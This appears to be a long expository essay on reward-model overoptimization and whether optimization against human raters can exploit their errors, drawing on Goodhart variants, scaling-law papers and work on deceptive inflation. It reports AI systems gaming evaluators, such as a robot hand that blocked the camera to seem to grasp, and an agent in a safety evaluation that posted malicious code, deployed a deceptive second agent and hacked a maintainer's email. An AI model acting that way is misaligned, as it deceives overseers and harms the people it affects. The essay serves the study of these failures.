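# Treating a Human Evaluator as a Reward Model That Optimization Can Overfit

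## Reward-model overoptimization and what changes when the proxy is a person

Overoptimization is a decline in real quality that happens when developers push a system too far toward a score that only approximates quality. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In language models, the best-studied case involves the reward model, a network that researchers train on human comparisons to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. The outputs of the policy, the AI system being trained, improve at first as its reward-model score rises. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising but the outputs get worse.

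Overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an overfitted model memorizes its training examples and does badly at the same task on new ones. An overoptimized model does get better at raising the score, but the score only approximates the intended goal.

A person's rating is an imperfect proxy for quality, as a reward model's score is. Reward models are used because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, but human raters also overlook mistakes and approve of things they would reject with more time and information. If the rise and fall in true quality comes from optimizing hard against any imperfect judge, it should also appear when the judge is a person. One objection is that people are too unlike a frozen network for the results to transfer. Another is that developers who keep collecting fresh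 feedback will catch the damage while it is small. All of these positions rely on the same experiments with reward models, which measured something narrower than what happens when the judge is a person.

### How training from human feedback works

Most later work follows a procedure that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied to summaries of Reddit posts. The OpenAI team started with a language model already trained to imitate human-written summaries, then went through three steps, which a developer can repeat.

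1. The policy and other sources supply summaries of the same post, and paid raters choose the better of two.
2. The researchers train a reward model r on those choices. For a post x, a preferred summary y₁ and a rejected one y₀, training minimizes −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred summary has a clearly higher score.
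3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy toward outputs that the reward model scores highly. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps. The researchers also subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

The method works well when used in moderation. Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%.

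Stiennon and colleagues then trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, weakening the penalty step by step to allow more optimization, and had human raters compare the results with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions became anti-correlated with the raters' preferences, so that summaries with higher scores tended to be liked less. Because the raters were human, this result rules out the idea that overoptimization is an artefact of simulated labels.

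### Measuring how hard an optimizer has pushed

To compare such policies, researchers usually measure how much optimization each one has undergone by its KL distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) from the starting policy, in nats. For a starting policy π₀ and an optimized policy π, this is the average of log[π(y)/π₀(y)] over outputs y drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies behave identically. At 5 nats, the optimized policy's outputs are, on geometric average, about 148 times (e⁵) as likely as they were under the starting policy.

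The simplest way to move away from the start involves no training at all. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n outputs from the starting policy, scores each with the proxy and keeps the highest. The distance then follows from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from assigning every possible output its percentile u, between 0 and 1, in the proxy's ordering. A single random draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning draws gives the formula. Ten samples give about 1.4 nats, a thousand give 5.9 and sixty thousand give 10.0. Each further nat takes roughly e times as many samples, so best-of-n needs little compute for the first few nats but an impractical amount for later ones.

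Stiennon and colleagues and many later papers gave the formula as an equality, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at most return the better one every time, so the true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among n draws, which is usually true of long free-text answers but not of yes-or-no verdicts.

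### The 2022 scaling experiments

Tracing the whole curve of rise and fall takes far more human labels than most teams can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project, had trained on human comparisons. They called it the gold model and defined its score as the true reward.

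The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. The researchers set aside a tenth of these for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and, separately, reinforcement learning with PPO, and measured the gold score at each stage. The policy came from the GPT-3 family and had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. They rescaled the scores so that the starting policy averages zero and the gold scores have a variance of one.

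Two simple curves fit the results. Write d for the square root of the KL distance, R for the gold score, and a and b for constants that depend on the proxy:

- for best-of-n, R = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·log d)

In both curves, a governs how fast quality improves at first, and b governs how fast the improvement erodes. The values of a and b differ between the two methods. The second curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so the researchers doubt that it holds very close to that point.

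For example, with invented coefficients a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks where its derivative, a − 2b·d, equals zero. This happens at d = a/(2b) = 2, a KL distance of 4 nats, and the peak height is a²/(4b) = 0.8.

| Samples n | KL distance (nats) | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
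| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

Four samples achieve almost two thirds of the available gain. Going from 147 samples to 60,000 loses a third of the available gain, but the proxy score rises throughout, so someone watching only that score would see no reason to stop. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). With a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7, or 7.4 nats, with a gold score of about 1.09.

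Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law using data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, the curve still fitted.

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization, with b falling smoothly and roughly logarithmically as proxy size increased. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher score and gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and brought no lasting benefit. However, the experiments covered only two policy sizes, and the result on the penalty could depend on training settings.

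KL distance is also a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning moves much further in KL than best-of-n for the same effect, partly because a policy can drift in directions unrelated to reward. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. A KL distance is therefore a poor indication of how much optimization pressure a judge has faced unless one also knows the method.

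### Four ways a proxy can fail

The curve alone does not show why quality falls. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and Gao and colleagues use this scheme to interpret their results.

In **regressional** Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the option with the highest proxy value also favors options whose noise happened to be high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best player. This effect occurs whenever a measure is inexact. If the noise is well behaved, though, expected quality still rises with the score, only more slowly than the score does. The top-scoring option will tend to be worse than its score suggests, but still better on average than one with a moderate score.

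In the **extremal** case, optimization pushes the system outside the range in which anyone observed the proxy and the goal moving together. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model will keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimized policies produce very long answers where a short one was preferable.

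A **causal** failure occurs when the proxy and the goal share a cause, but a policy raises the proxy by some other means that doesn't improve the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be longer, so length correlates with quality. A policy that adds words without adding information increases length but not quality. This failure starts with the first padded sentence, even when the answer isn't extremely long.

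In the **adversarial** case, an agent with its own goals knows how someone else will select and acts on that knowledge. The standard example, possibly apocryphal, is that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The AI equivalent is a policy that produces outputs to get past its evaluator.

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in the gold score to extremal effects, which they connected with the coefficient b. They thought regressional effects explained why the gold score climbs more slowly than the proxy score even before the peak. They did not measure the mechanisms separately, so these explanations are interpretations of the curves. They expected no adversarial effects, because the models of 2022 were too weak to carry out a strategy against a reward model, and they warned that their laws might break down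 once policies could do so.

Human judgment is vulnerable to all four. A tired rater's slip is noise, while a rater who trusts tidy formatting relies on a correlation with quality that a policy can exploit by improving the formatting alone. The relative sizes of these effects may differ from those for a reward model, and the experiments include no estimate of a or b for a person.

### How later work changed the laws

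Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in methods that have no separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy directly on the comparison data, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The researchers tested the best known of these, direct preference optimization (DPO), and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries at seven penalty strengths and had GPT-4 judge the results.

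Quality again rose and then fell as KL distance grew, except in the largest model trained with IPO, which showed little or no decline. In runs with a loose penalty, the best policy often appeared after a quarter of one pass through the data. The 2022 reinforcement-learning law fitted GPT-4's verdicts well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well, so these data do not favour the logarithmic form over it.

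Overoptimization can therefore occur without a network that an optimizer can query repeatedly. Rafailov and colleagues trace it to gaps in the data. A finite set of comparisons covers a tiny part of all possible responses, and many different policies fit it equally well, including some that assign most of their probability to responses nobody compared. Their smallest example has three responses. If one rater prefers the first to the second and another prefers the second to the first, the training loss is at its minimum both when the policy splits its choices evenly between those two and when it always gives the third, which no rater has seen.

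The latest revision concerns the amount of human data. Gao and colleagues had varied it but found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The log M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about the quality of any others, so no policy can do better on average than picking the best of those 2M. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of N random draws lies at most about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so this ceiling rises slowly as the dataset grows. To match the data, a developer should increase the budget K in step with log M, which means ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 extra nats.

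To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n up to 8,192. The square-root-of-log form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold score across proxy sizes when labels were exact. When random errors flipped about a third of the labels, it still explained about 95%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies, but the experiments do rule out growth in proportion to M or to its square root.

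The theory gives a ceiling on quality that levels off, but it does not by itself predict that quality will fall. In the same mathematical model, if the proxy equals each response's true expected quality given the data, raising the score raises expected quality by the same amount. Quality declines after a peak only if the proxy scores responses too high when the data provide little information about them. Whether people overrate unfamiliar outputs in this way is an empirical question. Aouad and colleagues leave to future work tests with human preferences and tests that train a policy instead of reweighting samples.

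### What the gold model leaves out about people

In the 2022 experiments, the gold model labeled pairs of outputs deterministically, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. By its own standard it made no errors, from the first label to the hundred-thousandth, and that standard did not shift after thousands of similar outputs. Gao and colleagues had tried drawing the labels at random in line with the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier, so they went back to deterministic labels.

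Human raters, by contrast, often disagree. In the summarization project, raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on only 73%. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which built a simulator of human feedback, found that a stand-in can match people on average and still behave differently under optimization. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another (66%). But policies trained on its consistent labels did not show the overoptimization that appeared with human annotators. Overoptimization reappeared when the AlpacaFarm team used a pool of 13 differently prompted simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

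That result is somewhat at odds with the 2022 curves, which show a clear decline under perfectly consistent labels. The two projects used different amounts of data, different models and different judges, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. At the least, the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about inferring human behaviour from a deterministic substitute.

The other limit, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is more serious for the question about people. Their set-up captures the mismatch between a reward model and the labels it was trained on, but not the mismatch between those labels and what people actually want, which is a further source of overoptimization. They mention raters who choose options that only appear to match their intent, and cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

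One of their sample questions, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the effect of this omission. At n = 10 the proxy's top choice was a sponge, the expected answer, which the gold model scored at 0.48. At n = 100 it was a tornado, which the proxy scored far higher than the sponge but the gold model scored at −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a laboured description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. The experiment therefore counts the pothole as the better answer. Most people would say that the gold model was wrong, but the experiment cannot detect that error. Single questions are erratic, as the researchers note, and the clean curves appear only in averages, but averaging over questions cannot reveal the gold model's own mistakes.

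### True quality, human rating and trained reward

Three quantities need separate names. True quality, Q, is what a rating is meant to measure, such as whether an answer is correct, or what the person would endorse with enough time and information. The human rating, H, is what the person actually gives. The trained reward, T, is a reward model's estimate of that rating. Put on a common scale, they satisfy a simple identity:

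T = Q + (H − Q) + (T − H)

The first bracket is the person's error and the second is the reward model's. An optimizer can raise T by improving the output or by enlarging either error, and nothing in the score distinguishes these cases.

The 2022 experiments concern only the second bracket. The gold model stood in for the person, and its score was defined as the truth, so the first bracket was always zero. When the proxy is a person, the rater takes the place of the small proxy network, and true quality takes the place of the gold model. The curves may keep their shape in this setup, but the experiments cannot show that they do.

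Stiennon and colleagues used real raters, but their well-known curve also compares T with H. It shows that people liked the summaries less as the reward model scored them higher, so the raters noticed the damage. Evaluator exploitation is a rise in human approval that comes from the evaluator's errors, so approval would keep going up instead. To detect it, a researcher needs a measure that doesn't depend on the rater's own judgment, such as known correct answers or a review by experts with more time.

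"Learning to summarize from human feedback" describes an earlier OpenAI project that trained on human feedback and produced summaries its raters judged good but its researchers judged fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, and by continuously checking that raters agreed with researchers. This remedy depends on researchers being able to tell a good output from a bad one, which is a reasonable assumption for a summary of a Reddit post but less so for work that is beyond the researchers too.

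Improving the reward model does not reduce the first bracket. Larger reward models and more comparisons bring T closer to H. A perfect reward model would make them equal, and the policy would then be optimizing the person's rating, including its errors.

### Three routes by which optimization reaches a person

*Selecting directly on ratings* means that a person reads several outputs and keeps the best, or a company tries several versions of a model and releases the one raters like most. The only error this selection can exploit is H − Q. The pressure stays low because people have to judge every candidate. Choosing the best of 16 answers applies at most 1.8 nats, and choosing the best of 60,000 would take a thousand hours for a single question, at a minute per answer.

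One route is to train on a reward model fitted to human ratings. The reward model is a surrogate that the optimizer can query freely in place of people, at almost no cost per judgment. The optimizer can exploit errors peculiar to the surrogate, which raters tend to notice when they see the results. It can also exploit errors the surrogate learned from the raters, if they made those errors consistently enough to leave a pattern in the data. Direct alignment methods also belong to this route, since they fit the same comparisons with an implicit reward model.

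*Training on user signals.* A user judges while using the product, with no instructions and no researcher checking the answers. Lambert lists implicit signals a company could collect, such as asking for a new answer, closing the tab or writing an angry message. These signals could reduce one known mismatch, because paid raters in a controlled setting may want different things from the people who use the system. They also arrive in large numbers at almost no cost, so a developer can do far more selection with them than with paid ratings. Even before that selection, they track true quality less closely than paid ratings do, because a user who closes the tab may have been misled or may have found the answer.

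## The view that the findings carry over to people

Whichever route optimization takes to a person, it can raise approval by enlarging the person's errors. Some researchers therefore expect human judgment to fail under pressure much as a reward model does. They did not derive this view from the 2022 scaling curves, and most of the arguments below are older than those curves. The arguments apply to any judge that learned from limited experience:

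1. A person's judgment of an output is a prediction of its quality. The person learned to make such predictions from limited experience, and often sees only part of the situation.
2. The errors in these predictions are partly systematic. They follow features of the output, and many people make them in the same direction.
3. An optimizer working for approval moves outputs toward whatever raises approval, including outputs unlike any that shaped the person's judgment.
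4. Therefore, approval and true quality come apart as optimization pressure grows.

The four Goodhart effects support different premises. Regressional Goodhart needs only the first, because any inexact prediction tends to overrate the outputs it ranks highest. Causal Goodhart relies on the second, as with the raters who trust tidy formatting. Extremal Goodhart supports the third, since a correlation that held for familiar outputs may fail for unfamiliar ones. Adversarial Goodhart strengthens the third, because an agent that can model its evaluator can look for weak points deliberately instead of finding them by chance.

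### Predictable errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), included the second premise in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, which appears on the institute's site. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* reproduces the passage in which he wrote that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors."

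A reward model averages out raters' random errors but learns errors that many raters share, such as a preference for confident wording. If a short rule describes a shared error, the model needs relatively few comparisons to learn it and will then apply it to every new output.

Yudkowsky draws a far stronger conclusion, that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the people giving them. The reader whose post reproduces the passage could not follow this point, and the second premise alone does not explain it. A bias toward confident wording makes answers less accurate, but concluding that the system would kill people requires further assumptions about its capability. *AGI Ruin* makes those assumptions. It concerns systems much smarter than people, which could probably escape control just by producing outputs that humans look at.

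The size of a systematic error also depends on how researchers ask the question. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that asking people whether they prefer A or B may give less accurate answers than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument. Some of the error therefore comes from the rating procedure, which a developer can change. Developers would need experiments to learn whether a change helps, and the essay notes that nobody knew how methods for learning from human reasoning would behave with real people.

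### Judgment outside familiar territory

Wei Dai, an independent researcher, developed the first and third premises under the name "human safety problems." Machine-learning systems often fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause mistakes, and on inputs unlike their training data. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be exempt. The wiki entry *Human safety problem* includes a blunter version that describes a person as "a really badly designed AI" that has passed tests only on "a very narrow distribution of inputs."

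Dai's first worry applies even to an AI that sincerely tries to find what people most want. It might search through options until it found one that some part of their motivation could not resist, such as a more powerful version of an addictive game. When someone asked it for help with a moral question, it might produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

His second worry is deliberate manipulation, where he thinks attackers have an advantage. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target now holds the desired view or acts on it, so an AI can learn to manipulate through ordinary optimization. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information and has no comparable test to train on.

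Dai also wrote that he had once thought of human misjudgments as something like software bugs, which appear in rare edge cases, but came to think that people judge sensibly only within a small, hard-to-define region of possible inputs, with bad judgment all around it. On the later view, an optimizer should reach bad judgments sooner, because almost any sustained movement away from ordinary outputs will lead to them, whereas finding a rare bug takes a long search. The later view rests on the analogy with machine learning, and Dai offered no measurements of people to support it.

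He granted that people have a safeguard, since they can check intuition and explicit reasoning against each other and feel confused when the two disagree. But he doubted that this would work under heavy optimization. Both can be wrong in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true, and a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other.

One reply to Dai was that a person's values cannot be wrong, because they are the standard by which they would be judged. This objection doesn't apply when quality means factual correctness. For questions of value, the argument that the findings carry over to people needs a standard beyond the person's immediate reaction, such as what they would endorse with enough time and information. Someone who rejects every such standard can still observe that an AI has changed a person's values, but has no grounds for calling the change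 a loss of quality.

An evolutionary argument suggests that human judgment might fail under persuasion stronger than the kind it evolved to resist. People evolved among others who tried to persuade them, often for their own advantage. Believing everything and believing nothing were both harmful, so resistance to bad arguments would have settled at a level suited to the persuaders of the time. An AI that writes sentences people rate above anything a human could write has optimized against their judgment harder than human persuaders do. Strong enough optimization should eventually make that judgment fail, even if nobody can predict how. Proponents suggest that social media may already apply more pressure than people evolved to withstand, because it selects the most contagious messages from an enormous supply.

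This argument gives no number for the threshold, which could lie just beyond the best of 16 answers or far beyond the best of a billion. Evolution also acted on persuaders, and if many generations of selection made people good at persuasion, there may be little room for improvement. In that case, AI may surpass humans at mathematics long before it surpasses them at persuasion.

### Christiano on attacks against human judgment

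Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback while at OpenAI, has long argued that human judgment has vulnerabilities much as software does. Any way of asking for a person's judgment will give bad results on many inputs, because of trickery, threats or a fault in the rating interface. An AI optimized aggressively for approval is likely to concentrate on those inputs. An AI trained to imitate people would inherit the same weaknesses.

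Christiano agreed with Dai that such inputs exist and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he thought the details of the problem and the available remedies differed considerably from those for security flaws in machine learning. So a person can accept that human evaluators and reward models are both exploitable without expecting them to fail in the same way.

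In November 2026 Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years," meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people could not stop them. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, described training on human ratings as a temporary fix because it rewards a high score and not actual help. Christiano put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. Days later, he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few model generations, but thinks no single current approach has better than even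 odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

These estimates depend on how soon superintelligence arrives and whether developers or governments slow down, as well as on raters' errors. The incident in the lectures that bears most directly on the third premise comes from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software-hosting site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in the way, it created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. It also hacked the maintainer's email.

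Models are now capable enough to produce the adversarial effects that Gao and colleagues discounted in 2022. However, the maintainer was an obstacle to the agent's task and was not rating its work for training. The incident is evidence that agents can deceive people to achieve a goal, but nobody measured whether approval rose while quality fell.

### The robot hand and evaluators who see only part of the situation

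The first clear example of the mechanism involved a much weaker system and no planning. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, trained simulated robots from human feedback. People chose the better of two short video clips, and a reward model trained on their choices guided the robot's learning. One robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the raters as if it were grasping it. The researchers responded by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

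All three premises hold here. The raters inferred a grasp from a flat image. Anyone looking through that camera would tend to make the same mistake, so the reward model could learn it. Training then led the hand to a position that a real attempt to grasp would be unlikely to produce. But the researchers did not publish a curve of approval against successful grasps, so the example does not show that the hand improved before it got worse. The error was also easy to correct once the researchers noticed it, because they could tell whether the hand was holding anything.

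Leon Lang, Davis Foote, Stuart Russell, Erik Jenner and Scott Emmons generalized the mechanism in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a 2024 paper on evaluators who observe only part of what happens. Emmons explained to Filan in an interview, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, that evaluators use what they can see to form a belief about how well the task went, and training rewards the policy according to that belief.

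As before, let Q be true quality and H the evaluator's rating, here equal to that belief. The average error has two parts: E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates quality, and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates it. Then

H = Q + E⁺ − E⁻

The policy with the highest possible H may not be the one with the highest possible Q. In that case, its Q is lower than the Q-maximizing policy's, while its H is at least as high. By the equation, its E⁺ must then be higher, its E⁻ lower, or both. Ties aside, this gives the paper's main theorem, that the approval-maximizing policy must show at least one of two failures relative to the truly best policy.

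- **Deceptive inflation** raises the evaluator's overestimation, and the evaluator's overall estimate rises with it.
- **Overjustification** reduces the evaluator's underestimation, but at a cost to the task itself.

Emmons illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. The child engages in deceptive inflation if he sweeps debris under the couch, and in overjustification if he carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working, even though this takes longer and interrupts their television. The numbers below are invented averages over many days.

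| What the child does | Q | E⁺ | E⁻ | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans by the shortest route | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Detours through the living room | 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Sweeps debris under the couch | 4 | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Training on the parents' estimate favors hiding things under the couch. If the parents start looking there, the detour wins the most approval, still more than the plain, efficient job.

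Emmons and his co-authors deliberately defined "deceptive" behavior by its effects, not by what goes on inside the AI. Behavior found by trial and error therefore qualifies if it misleads the evaluator and earns a higher rating. The robot hand could meet that definition without any model of the people watching it.

Overjustification is a different kind of loss because it leaves the evaluator better informed. Filan suggested that a developer who is worried about mistakes might welcome it. An AI that spends effort on showing its work does the task less well but gives people a better chance of catching errors. So a fall in quality under optimization for approval doesn't always mean that people are being fooled.

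The theorem compares the best policy for H with the best policy for Q, without considering the policy that training started from or the path it took from there. If the child began by doing nothing, with a quality of zero, then sweeping debris under the couch raises quality to 4. His parents would get less than half of what they could have had, but quality would have risen throughout. Overoptimization in the sense used in the 2022 experiments means that quality peaks and then declines, which partial observation does not guarantee.

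### A gap, a plateau or a decline

The premises imply at least that outputs chosen for high approval are worse than their ratings suggest. This is the regressional effect, and it need not do any harm. Suppose a rating is the sum of quality and error, which are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Expected quality is then the rating multiplied by quality's share of the total variance. If the two variances are equal, an output rated 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. If the error has ten times the variance of quality, an output rated 11 has an expected quality of only 1, but selecting for higher ratings would still raise expected quality.

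Quality levels off or falls only if the rater's largest errors are concentrated in particular outputs, and the result then depends on how good those outputs are. Suppose a rater judges ordinary outputs perfectly, and the quality of those outputs follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. One output in a thousand contains a trick that earns a rating of 10 regardless of quality. A developer picks the highest-rated of n outputs. The table gives the average quality of the chosen output when outputs with tricks are good (3), average (0) or harmful (−3).

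| Samples n | Average rating | Quality, good tricks | Quality, average tricks | Quality, harmful tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.90 | 1.79 | 1.74 | 1.69 |
| 100 | 3.22 | 2.55 | 2.27 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 7.51 | 3.09 | 1.19 | −0.71 |
| 10,000 | 10.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 |

The ratings are identical in all three cases. With good tricks, quality levels off near 3. With average tricks, it rises and then returns to where it started, and with harmful ones it ends well below the start. The rater's errors can be exploited in every case, so a developer who knows only that they exist cannot tell which case applies.

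How often the tricks occur matters as much as how good they are. If only one output in a million contained a trick, the best of 10,000 would include one about 1% of the time, and quality would still be rising. Dai's two pictures of human judgment lead to different predictions here. Reinforcement learning complicates the estimate. Each rewarded trick makes similar outputs more likely, so training can reach rare errors with fewer samples than blind selection needs.

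The stronger conclusion therefore also requires the premise that the outputs people overrate most are worse than the ones they displace. This is most plausible when making an output look good interferes with making it good. For example, a robot hand that is blocking the camera is not grasping the object, and time spent on sounding certain leaves less time for checking facts. The premise is less plausible when the same output can both look good and be good, as when a correct proof is also neatly set out.

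How far the findings carry over to people also depends on what the person can check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that overseeing smarter systems is hard because there is no ground truth, and that oversight is much easier when a person can read a transcript and see directly whether something is wrong. In mathematics, a harder theorem may need a longer proof, but the individual steps need not be harder to check, so a person who judges each step separately gives the optimizer little to exploit. A long policy recommendation can't be checked this way, so the reader has to judge the whole argument at once and may have to wait years to find out whether it was right.

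## The view that a person is too unlike a fixed reward model

The reward models in the 2022 experiments stayed fixed while the researchers optimized policies against them. They gave the same output the same score every time, at almost no cost, and earlier outputs did not affect later scores. People differ in all these ways. Those who reject the analogy can accept that people make predictable mistakes, but they doubt that an optimizer can find and reuse those mistakes often enough to make approval diverge far from quality.

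### Where the comparison breaks down

Several of the differences make it harder to search for outputs that people overrate. A reward model can score 60,000 answers to one question as if each were the first, but nobody can reset a person between answers. An optimizer therefore can't test two versions of a trick on the same person under equal conditions. It can try them on two similar people, but differences between the people make the comparison less reliable.

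A person also provides no gradients. An attacker who has a network's weights can calculate how a small change to the input would change the score, and repeatedly make changes that raise it. With a person, the attacker sees only the rating. But this difference matters less than it might seem, because the standard training methods don't use such gradients either. Best-of-n and PPO need only scores, and Gao and colleagues found that quality rose and then fell with both.

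Human answers are also slow and expensive, which limits how many outputs a developer can show to people. But a surrogate may remove much of that limit.

A person can refuse to continue, whereas a reward model returns a number for any input. A user who feels manipulated can close the tab, and a rater can report a disturbing output to the researchers. Refusal could cut short the long interactions in which an AI might gradually wear someone down. But it protects only people who notice that something is wrong, and a user who enjoys flattery has no reason to leave.

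Other differences count against the premise that human errors are systematic and shared. A person's judgment varies with mood and tiredness, so a trick that works one day may fail the next. People also differ in what they know and what they find convincing. Suppose one trick adds 2 points to the ratings of one person in ten and nothing to anyone else's, while another adds half a point to everyone's. The first raises the average rating by only 0.2 points, so training favors the second. Variety among people thus helps protect them from tricks that exploit personal weaknesses, but not from those that exploit the shared errors on which the opposing argument relies. An AI that adapts to each user could exploit personal weaknesses as well.

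People can also check facts outside the conversation, which weakens the premise that their judgment is only a prediction from limited experience. A rater can look up a citation, run the code or ask a colleague. In the robot-hand experiment, a rater who could move the camera would have seen that the hand was empty. But checking takes time, and a rater with hundreds of comparisons to finish may not do it.

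The remaining difference is memory. Its importance is easiest to see in a game where researchers have found a reliable way to beat a machine stronger than any human player.

### A Go program that could not learn from losing

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by drawing the program into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Tony Wang, the first author and a novice at Go, beat the same adversary convincingly, according to the project page *Human games*.

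Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and a strong amateur player, learned the adversary's method and used it to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, without computer help during the games. The method exploits a blind spot about stones connected in a closed loop, a pattern that rarely arises in normal play. A forum discussion of his wins, *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, turned to whether a similar trick could work on a human professional. The person who started the discussion doubted that anyone could find one that another human could easily learn, and added that professionals "probably wouldn't fall for it twice" even if it existed.

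Some commenters attributed the difference to how the adversary had trained. It had played a frozen copy of KataGo as often as it needed to, and the copy learned nothing from losing. Doing the same with a human champion would require erasing the champion's memory after each game. One commenter imagined a program that travels back in time after every game to play the same professional millions of times, while a weaker expert studies the results. The expert might or might not discover a mistake that the professional makes reliably and has never noticed.

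On this view, human experts may well have blind spots like KataGo's, but nobody can run the search that would expose them. A professional who lost to a trick that exploited one would also remember it, and other players would hear about it, whereas KataGo would keep losing until someone retrained it.

Other commenters replied that nobody has systematically optimized against human cognition, so the lack of known exploits is weak evidence that none exist. Chess players already prepare moves that are not objectively best but give human opponents trouble. Con artists and stage magicians learn tricks that work on many people, and some people stay in abusive relationships after repeated harm.

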